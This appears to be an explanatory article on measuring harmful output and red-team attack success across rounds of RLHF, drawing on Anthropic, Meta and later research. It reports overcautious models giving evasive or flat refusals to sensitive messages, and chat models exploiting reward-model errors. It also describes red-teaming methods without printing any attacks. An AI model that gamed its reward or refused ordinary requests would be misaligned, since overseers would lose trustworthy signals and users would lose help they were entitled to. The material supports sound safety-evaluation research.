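# How harmful output and red-team success change across rounds of RLHF

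## Training rounds, checkpoints and measures of harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of what the models write. During pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it answers questions erratically and does not reliably refuse dangerous ones. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, and RLHF is one way to do this. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is now one of a larger family of "post-training" methods, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

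Safety was an early application of RLHF. Developers paid people to provoke harmful output from a model, a practice called red teaming, and used the results in training. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 published accounts of assistants they trained in repeated rounds, with new human judgements each time. Fewer attacks should succeed as rounds and safety data accumulate. Whether a published figure shows this depends on what changed between versions and what the developers counted.

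### One round of RLHF

A round begins with people comparing responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful response, while workers on the red-teaming task tried to draw out something harmful and chose the more harmful one. Meta's procedure in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) was similar, except that annotators picked the safer response to a risky prompt and also recorded whether each response was safe.

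Meta's extra labels show that both responses were safe in 47% of its safety comparisons and both were unsafe in 35%. Only the remaining 18% paired a safe response with an unsafe one. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call a comparison a very sparse signal, since it records which response won but little about why.

To train a chat model on such choices, developers need a number for any response the model might produce. A reward model supplies it (Anthropic's papers call this a preference model). Developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, r. The difference between two scores then gives the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second:

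P(first preferred) = σ(r_first − r_second), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests. Training adjusts the reward model until people's actual choices come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here "chosen" means the better response, so Anthropic's red-team labels are reversed before they enter the formula. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding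 the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A score of 3 from one round's reward model therefore need not mean the same as a 3 from the next round's.

Next, developers train the chat model against the reward model. The chat model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed far enough, this process finds text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

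total reward = r − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities for pieces of text have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a reward point. They suspected it might be unnecessary. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. It also used a simpler method, rejection sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward-model score and fine-tunes the chat model on it.

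Annotators then compare the new version's responses, which keeps the reward model accurate on the kind of text the chat model now writes. Developers still have to decide what to carry over between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) varied three of these decisions: which comparisons to reuse, how to combine old and new reward models, and which weights the chat model starts from. The experiment used four rounds and a chat model of 410 million parameters, with a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. Pooling all the comparisons gathered so far worked best. The original fine-tuned model was the most robust starting point for each round, whereas models that continued from the previous round's weights could not recover from earlier damage. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods. The experiment scored general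 instruction-following, so it is no evidence about harm, but it suggests that the number of RLHF rounds doesn't fully describe how a model was trained.

### Three meanings of "successive checkpoints"

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. In the simplest sense, successive checkpoints are the versions produced by successive rounds of RLHF, such as Meta's RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The comparison data, the reward model and the chat model's weights all change from one version to the next.

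Researchers also save copies of the model, often called snapshots, at intervals during a single training run. All the snapshots come from the same comparisons and the same reward model, but later ones have had more optimisation. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots to check whether a rising reward-model score corresponded to responses that people preferred. If harm falls from one snapshot to the next, the cause is longer training on the same data rather than new data.

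Between successive product releases, the pretrained model usually changes too. For Llama 2, Meta changed how it cleaned and mixed its training data, trained on more text than for Llama 1, and doubled the length of text the model could take in. Such changes can raise or lower harmfulness before any safety training begins. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic text, Touvron and colleagues found that 23.1% of output from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 was toxic, compared with 26.1% for its Llama 2 successor. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the rate fell from 23.0% to 21.3%.

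### The measures

**Violation rate** is the percentage of test prompts for which a judge decides that the model's response breaks the safety guidelines. Meta's main version used about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2.

A model can do well on this measure by writing very little. Touvron and colleagues attributed the low violation rate of Falcon, a rival open model, partly to its answers being only a sentence or two long. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found some, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, that a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the usage policies on which the set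 was based.

**Attack success rate** is the percentage of red-team attempts that obtain a harmful response. If 30 of 200 attempts work, it is 15%. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Many studies count a goal, such as obtaining a phishing page, as achieved if any one of many tries succeeds. A prompt that works 1% of the time on a single try has a probability of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 0.31 for the 160 plain prompts with one response each. Chouldechova's team got 0.83 without a better attack, by drawing 50 responses per prompt at a setting that makes output more random. The two studies used different judges, but the team expected the judges to mostly agree.

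**Successful attacks per hour**, which Meta writes as γ, is the average number of violation-triggering prompts that one red-teamer finds in an hour. If 20 people work for two hours each and find 30 such prompts, γ is 30/40, or 0.75. A lower γ indicates a safer model. Unlike a percentage, γ reflects the effort needed for a successful attack, but it also depends on how fast people work. Someone who makes 12 attempts an hour and succeeds with 5% of them scores 0.6. If the next version of the model writes longer replies and the same person makes only 6 attempts an hour, γ drops to 0.3 even though the attack success rate hasn't changed.

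**Elo scores** come from chess. People compare the responses of two models many times, and a fitting procedure converts the win rates into ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo_A − Elo_B)/400))

For a 100-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, and the win rate is 1/1.56, about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%. (Bai and colleagues print the exponent without the minus sign, which gives the weaker model's win rate.) The formula is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, so a one-point difference in reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. Again, only differences between scores are meaningful. If people find model A less harmful than model B in 64% of comparisons, both models might produce harmful text most of the time, or hardly ever.

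**Mean reward-model score** is the average score that a reward model gives to a checkpoint's responses on a set of prompts. It is easy to compute, and Meta used it to choose among candidate models within each round before human raters checked the major versions. The mean can rise even when the worst response gets worse. For example, four responses that score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.65. If the next checkpoint scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, the mean rises to 0.74, although the one dangerous response has become more dangerous. Comparisons across rounds also have to use the same reward model for every version, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

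### What a clean test needs

The claim that more safety data leads to fewer successful attacks is a claim about cause and effect. A clean test of it needs four things:

1. Every version starts from the same pretrained model.
2. Only the safety data varies.
3. The judge is independent of the reward model used in training.
4. The attackers have constant skill and may adapt to each version.

The ToxiGen figures are reason enough for the first. They also rule out most comparisons between product releases.

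Varying only the safety data is hard in ordinary development. A new round tends to bring new helpfulness data and a retrained reward model, and sometimes a new algorithm. Meta, for example, used only rejection sampling for its earlier versions and then added PPO. A series of rounds can show that the combined changes worked, but not which of them were responsible. A cleaner design is to train several models on the same helpfulness data with the same settings, varying only the amount of safety data.

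An independent judge matters because training pushes the chat model towards whatever its reward model scores highly, errors included. Bai and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a chat model against one preference model and scored it with both. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the chat model had begun to exploit it. This check can still miss errors that both preference models share because their data came from the same pool. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the gold judge gave negative scores to first-round chat models that had drifted far enough from their starting point.

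Independence does not make a judge accurate, and human judges disagree among themselves too. For comparisons over time, what matters most is whether the judge makes the same errors on every version. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true harmful-response rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.60. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 0.46. The second system looks 14 points safer, although the true rates are the same. Safety training is likely to shift a judge's error rates in this way because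 it changes how a model words its replies. The same paper cites a case in which two automated judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

Attackers need to be free to adapt because developers feed successful attacks back into training, as Meta did after its red-team exercises. A model may then resist earlier prompts but remain open to new ones, which a fixed test set cannot detect. However, people who attack successive versions gain experience, and the workforce turns over. Bai and colleagues did not hold their pool of crowdworkers fixed. They thought its quality had probably improved over the project, and that workers who had done the task many times may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. A safer model can look unchanged if red-teamers improve between rounds, and an unchanged model can look safer if they are tired or less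 able. Developers can avoid this by testing all the versions in the same period, with attackers assigned to them at random for equal hours. The logistics are manageable, since Anthropic often had several of its models available to crowdworkers at once.

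## Anthropic's weekly-updated assistant, 2022

In the last phase of the project that Bai and colleagues described in April 2022, Anthropic produced a new version of its assistant about once a week. Wolf and colleagues trace iterated RLHF back to this project. The project provides good evidence that repeated rounds can make an assistant more helpful, but little evidence about safety, because the weekly rounds added no safety data.

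### Three batches of comparisons

The assistant had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic started from a "context-distilled" model, which it had trained to behave as though every conversation began with example dialogues featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This model generated the responses for the base batch of comparisons. For the next batch, Anthropic applied rejection sampling to the same model, usually generating 16 responses per prompt and selecting among them with a preference model trained on the base batch. The final "online" batch came from a succession of RLHF models over about five weeks.

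| Batch | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons | Red-team share of all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 31% |
| Online | 22,000 | 0 | 27% |

All the red-team comparisons in these batches came from models that had not yet been through RLHF, so the usual cycle of attacking the current version and training on the successful attacks never ran. The share of safety data fell from about half to about a quarter as helpfulness data accumulated. Any drop in the assistant's harmfulness during those five weeks was not due to new safety comparisons, though the shrinking share of safety data might have contributed to any rise.

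The weekly versions differed mainly in how much data Anthropic had when it trained their preference models, but Anthropic also deployed models trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-team data, so the versions don't form a consistent series either.

### Why Anthropic kept collecting new data

Bai and colleagues ran weekly rounds because of a weakness in the preference model. A preference model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the gap between the two scores predicts. They checked calibration on comparisons kept out of training. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with its rankings a little more often than it predicted.

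The team tested the preference model on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model, so this test alone doesn't prove that the high scores were wrong. The split-data experiment is stronger evidence, because the preference model used for training in that experiment came to overrate the chat model's responses.

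Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it pushes the chat model towards high-scoring responses, where the preference model has had the fewest examples to learn from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a distribution shift, since the reward model learns from the starting model's responses but has to score those of a model that has since changed. It proposes retraining the reward model in stages, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current model would be likely to write. This led to a higher final reward while standard PPO stagnated, so some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without new labels.

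Anthropic collected new labels by having crowdworkers compare responses from its best current assistant. Training had optimised the assistant for high scores, so these responses were likely to fall in the upper range, where data was sparse. The team added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, then trained new preference models and assistants from scratch.

One concern was that RLHF makes a model's output less varied, which limits what crowdworkers can compare. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by simultaneously deploying snapshots from different rounds and different points in training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) raises a related objection, that data collection in iterated RLHF usually relies on the model's own randomness to produce informative responses.

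The new data extended the upper range of response quality. The final preference model scored online responses higher than those from rejection sampling, and scored both higher than base responses. It predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data. The team took the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to rank. Noisy labels must also cause some of the errors, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

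### Tests of the weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from the training runs of two online assistants, one trained on both helpfulness and red-team data and the other on helpfulness data alone. Both assistants improved substantially over the context-distilled model they started from. The Elo scores for both assistants measured only helpfulness.

The gains were smaller than the preference model predicted, partly because training and testing used different kinds of conversations. During training, the chat model wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the two competing models wrote every turn on the assistant's side. When the team applied the preference model to the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human results, though a gap remained. A preference-model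 score on stored prompts can therefore overstate progress even before the chat model learns to exploit flaws in the preference model.

Besides its weekly updates, the online assistant had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings than earlier RLHF models. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter assistants that differed only in their comparison data. One was trained on about 44,000 base comparisons, and the other on the same number divided equally among the base, rejection-sampling and online batches. Crowdworkers judged snapshots of both and clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

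This is the paper's best evidence that data from improved models is more useful than the same amount of data from the original one. The experiment is close to a clean test, since both assistants started from the same model, trained on equal amounts of data and were judged by people. But both trained only on helpfulness. The mixture also contained as much rejection-sampling data as online data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. If the crowdworkers improved over the project, as the team suspected, the later batches may have had better labels as well as better responses.

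### When further rounds stop helping

Anthropic's experiment compared two pools of data, so it can't show how the benefit changes from one round to the next. Later researchers studied this in simulations with a "gold" reward model, which can label any number of responses cheaply.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. As reinforcement learning continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. They described the curve with a simple formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the data:

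gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The α term is the steady gain from optimisation, and the β term is the growing loss from exploiting the reward model's errors. The formula also gives a rough prediction for repeated rounds. Suppose that a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, that α and β stay constant, and that the distances simply add up. Each round covers d/k, so the total is:

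k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d) + β × d × log k

The last term is the benefit of using k rounds instead of one. It grows with the logarithm of k, so each additional round contributes less. The second round adds 0.69 × βd, the third adds 0.41 × βd, and the fourth adds 0.29 × βd. The prediction can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because Gao and colleagues expected their formula to fail very close to the starting model. It also fits Anthropic's procedure only loosely, because it assumes that each round continues from where the previous one stopped, whereas Anthropic returned to the starting model every time.

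The simulation by Wolf and colleagues tested actual rounds, and its gains also shrank. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of the four rounds, the chat model answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback, and the gold model labelled pairs of those answers. The team then trained the chat model for 6,000 steps and tested it throughout on 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

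Pooling was the best way to reuse comparisons, but it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still worked much better than a single round, so fresh data helped by itself, and adding more data helped further. Pooling's advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Above about 200, first-round models collapsed, while the fourth-round models in these comparisons kept positive gold scores.

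Combining reward models took less compute than training on an ever-larger pool of data, but was less effective. Averaging the scores or weights of the smaller reward models was no better than using the latest one alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched training on pooled data by the fourth round.

Chat models that continued from the previous round's weights over-optimised again in the second round. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth because their output had become too uniform for further training to help. Models that started partway between the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily on average, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover. Anthropic pooled its data and restarted from the same model every time, the two choices that performed best in this simulation. Even with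 both choices, the simulation still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) give a more pessimistic account in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. In repeated rounds, the current reward model scores each response, and the response also becomes training data that changes the next reward model. Standard RLHF optimises only the immediate score. They argue that a chat model can then settle on poor responses that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those responses can reinforce the error. They call this "alignment collapse". In a small simulation with a known objective, standard iterated RLHF approached the best answer and then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the objective, and a larger reward model could substantially improve the outcome.

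Their evidence from language models is weaker. They used a chat model with about a billion parameters and trained only the final scoring layer of the reward model. A corrected method that accounted for each response's effect on the next reward model won 63% of decided comparisons against ordinary iterated RLHF, but it needed the simulated human's preferences to calculate the correction. A version that didn't need them won 55%, and 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties. These results show that the correction helped, but not that ordinary rounds made the chat model worse. Anthropic was probably less exposed to this failure, because its largest preference models were the same size as its assistant and larger preference models were more robust in its tests.

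### What the paper reports about harm

Bai and colleagues measured harmful output, which none of these simulations did, by computing a separate harmlessness Elo score from crowdworkers' choices. Assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. This is the paper's clearest evidence that safety data reduces harm, although it only compares training on some safety data with training on none. The scores are relative, so they don't show how often an attack succeeded. The team also said it had focused on average behaviour and not addressed the worst case. Anthropic analysed its crowdworkers' attacks in a separate study later in 2022.

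The same plot compares the online assistant with a "static" one trained on the base and rejection-sampling batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online assistant overall. Both used the same 44,000 red-team comparisons, so any difference in harmlessness must come from other changes. The online assistant had more helpfulness data, made four passes over each batch of responses during reinforcement learning instead of one, and used a preference model that could process conversations twice as long.

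The team varied the share of safety data in small steps only when training preference models, so the experiment doesn't show how the share affects an assistant's resistance to attack. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and raised the red-team share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. With helpfulness data alone, preference models did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful response, probably because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one. Larger preference models were less sensitive to the exact mixture, and for them having some data of both kinds seems to matter more than the proportion. In a related test, giving red-team comparisons ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model.

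The team also tested the online assistant throughout its final training run, using stored pairs of responses that crowdworkers had compared. They measured how often the assistant gave a higher average log-probability to the words of the better response. On red-team pairs, this accuracy did not seem to improve during training. The team suspected that the cause was the large fraction of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage.

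The assistant's own responses may have become less harmful even though this line is flat. The stored responses came from earlier models, and an assistant that has learned to refuse may be unlikely to write either response in a stored pair. But the result is not evidence that harmlessness improved, and it shows that the mix of prompts may matter as well as the mix of comparisons.

The high proportion of helpfulness prompts was a response to an earlier failure. Many of the project's earlier RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. One such model's scores on red-team prompts had risen to the extreme upper end of the range in the preference model's training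 data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still within the normal range. The team expected such a model to be very hard to red-team but not very helpful, so measuring only successful attacks would have made it look like a success.

The labelling method contributed to the assistant's flat refusals. To explore how far an attacker could lead its models, Anthropic had red-teamers choose the more harmful response. The conversation continued from that response, so later turns rarely contained a good answer to a dangerous request. The preference model therefore learned what to penalise but had few examples of what to reward. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well under those conditions. The team had hoped for something closer to "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and tries to change the user's mind.

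In a later outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the responses that Anthropic's published dataset marks as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to respond properly, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the other response in the pair. That last figure may be somewhat too high, because the auditors accepted the crowdworkers' idea of what counted as a harmful request, and some of those requests were trivial, such as a question about what to write with alphabet soup.

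These proportions support Anthropic's diagnosis. A preference model trained on such pairs learns to rank incoherent answers above toxic ones, and often one harmful answer above another. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on the dataset and found that it could lead to needless refusals that affected some demographic groups more than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-team portion than in the helpfulness portion, so a model could learn to associate them with danger.

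Raising the fraction of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem for the online assistant. Bai and colleagues also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response to a harmful request. Early trials had shown that this would need clearer instructions, because people trying to provoke harmful behaviour sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply. In later work, Anthropic changed its instructions to ask crowdworkers not to reward evasive answers.

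## Anthropic's red-team study of RLHF models, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports ratings for individual attacks, whereas Anthropic's weekly rounds produced relative harmlessness scores but no count of successful attacks. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The study compares safety interventions and model sizes, not successive rounds of RLHF, so it can show whether one application of safety training helped but not whether a second or third would help more.

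### Four model types at three sizes

| Model type | Safety intervention | Attacks at 2.7B parameters | Attacks at 13B | Attacks at 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; one example conversation sets the format | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 responses, and a preference model picks the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
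| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trains the prompted model to score well with the preference model | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The preference model learned about harm from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, which is why that model received almost half of all the attacks. The RLHF model therefore differs from the prompted model by one round of safety training. The 7,871 attacks on the RLHF models could have supplied data for a second round, but the study ends with the first. Comparing model sizes is also complicated, because Anthropic paired larger chat models with larger preference models.

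Crowdworkers did the same red-teaming task that Bai and colleagues had used, choosing between two responses at every turn of a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it is a poor measure of how often a single response is harmful. If each response had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a four-turn conversation with two responses per turn would have a 34% chance of containing at least one harmful response.

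Anthropic assigned crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. This strengthens the study because workers couldn't go easy on a model they expected to be safe. But assignment can't have been random across all four model types for the whole period, because the rejection-sampling and RLHF models depended on data from earlier attacks on the prompted model.

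The attackers also varied in skill and output. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some submitted many near-identical attempts, which paid well because Anthropic paid most workers per batch of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed the results with a statistical model that adjusted for each person's average effectiveness, the harmfulness of their stated plan and the platform that recruited them, and the main results held. But the adjustment doesn't account for improvement with practice. If crowdworkers got better over the months, the RLHF models faced stronger attackers than the prompted model did, and the study would understate the benefit of RLHF training.

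### Results by measure

By the crowdworkers' own ratings, rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack. Plain and prompted models were about equally vulnerable, and attack success showed no clear trend with model size. Crowdworkers reported success about 35% of the time across all the models, but 56% of the attacks were on prompted models and only 20% were on RLHF models, so this figure isn't the success rate against RLHF models.

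For the second measure, the team used the preference model to score every response in a conversation, with higher scores meaning less harm, and kept the lowest score. On this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no such trend. At 52 billion parameters, RLHF and rejection sampling scored about the same.

The weak result for prompting surprised the team because, in earlier tests on a fixed set of prompts, the same kind of prompting had reduced toxic output, especially from larger models. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the test prompts may have been less adversarial than a live attacker's. An intervention can therefore look effective on a fixed test set and do almost nothing against people who adapt to the model's replies.

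The success of rejection sampling is less surprising, because choosing among 16 responses can filter out most harmful ones. Suppose half of the prompted model's responses to a request are harmful and the preference model ranks them perfectly. The attacker then sees a harmful response only if at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, which happens about once in 3,900 attempts. Most of the attacks that still succeeded must have exploited ranking errors or requests that the prompted model almost always answered harmfully.

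Ganguli and colleagues believed that the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers, which neither measure penalises. They didn't count how many answers were evasive.

### The problem with the harmlessness score

The trend with size in the RLHF models is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF trained these models to maximise harmlessness, so good scores were expected. Rejection sampling has the same problem, because the preference model that scored the responses also chose them. Larger RLHF models may have been safer, or they may have been better at writing responses that the preference model scored highly. The crowdworkers' ratings are the only measure here that doesn't depend on the preference model, and they show no clear trend with size.

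Conversations that crowdworkers rated as more successful tended to have lower harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely at every rating.

Some of that variation may be systematic. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, sorted the released attacks by type of harm. Among attacks with the top rating of 4, the preference model scored conversations about private or safety-critical information as less harmful than those about malicious uses or hateful content. Such responses may really be less harmful, and the information group contained only 309 successful attacks. But if the preference model underrates this kind of harm, training does less to discourage it, and the model's scores also understate the harm that remains.

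Anthropic's two-page summary of the paper, also titled *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, stated that red-team data can "harden" models against attack and supported this with a chart of the harmlessness score. Anthropic had data for a more independent test, because three reviewers had each judged a sample of 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size. The paper used their judgements to measure agreement and compare types of harm, but it didn't report an overall success rate for each model.

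### Disagreement about what counts as success

Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares the agreement between raters with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For the original attacker and the three reviewers together, it was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the team treated ratings of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure. With the same two categories, kappa among the reviewers alone was 0.55. The team described the agreement as poor to fair.

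Raters can make many errors and still reach a kappa of 0.49. Suppose a third of attacks truly succeed, and each rater independently recognises 80% of the successes but wrongly counts 10% of the failures as successes. Their kappa would be 0.49, and any two raters would disagree about 23% of the attacks.

Now suppose that these raters assess two checkpoints whose true attack success rates are 40% and 20%. With the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the measured rates are:

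- First checkpoint: 0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 38%
- Second checkpoint: 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%

With these measurement errors, a 20-point improvement looks like 14 points, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many attacks. Even a model that resisted every attack would have a measured attack success rate of 10%.

At least the direction of the change is right in this example, because the raters make the same errors on both checkpoints. If the second checkpoint's replies were harder to judge, and raters wrongly counted 25% of failed attacks on it as successes, its measured rate would be 36%, and almost all of the measured improvement would disappear.

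Later studies show that this concern is realistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels. On plain harmful requests, one judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's, in samples where guessing would score 50%. The researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so these figures probably understate accuracy on ordinary output. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that a judge's accuracy may also vary between checkpoints.

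Human agreement can also vary with the model. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.818 for harm ratings of GPT-4o's output and 0.689 for Pixtral 12B's. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, raters within some racial and ethnic groups agreed with each other more than raters within others. Disagreement may therefore be partly systematic, and a change in the workforce between rounds could shift the measured success rate even if the model stayed the same.

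Developers can correct for a judge's errors, but they need to measure those errors separately on each checkpoint. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed why using two models' answers to exam questions. In one subject, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave the wrong ranking with high confidence. The test measured correctness, not harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Ganguli and colleagues reported one set of kappas for the prompted and RLHF models combined, so readers can't tell from them whether RLHF made responses harder to judge.

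### How the definition of success changes the result

Some disagreement comes from differing definitions rather than mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, 23 gave none, and most of the rest adopted an earlier definition or left the decision to the judging model.

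The team then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They used two published attack methods to send 520 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 2,080 responses. They scored these responses with eight evaluators: a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four different sets of instructions for GPT-4o. The first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack.

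That attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, according to the human labels. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but almost all of those were failed attacks. The 112 disputed responses included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator considered successful. Evaluators can therefore agree on most responses while disagreeing about most of the successful attacks, and this becomes more likely as safety training makes successes rarer.

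Two of the evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 is the later release, so whether safety appeared to have improved could depend on the evaluator. Only the gap found by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, and it came largely from an obvious error. The tool flagged 32 Llama 3 responses that appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. With such an evaluator, a checkpoint that explains its refusals could look more harmful than one that refuses in a few words. The HarmBench classifier made the opposite error, missing 14 cases in which Llama 3 provided misinformation on request.

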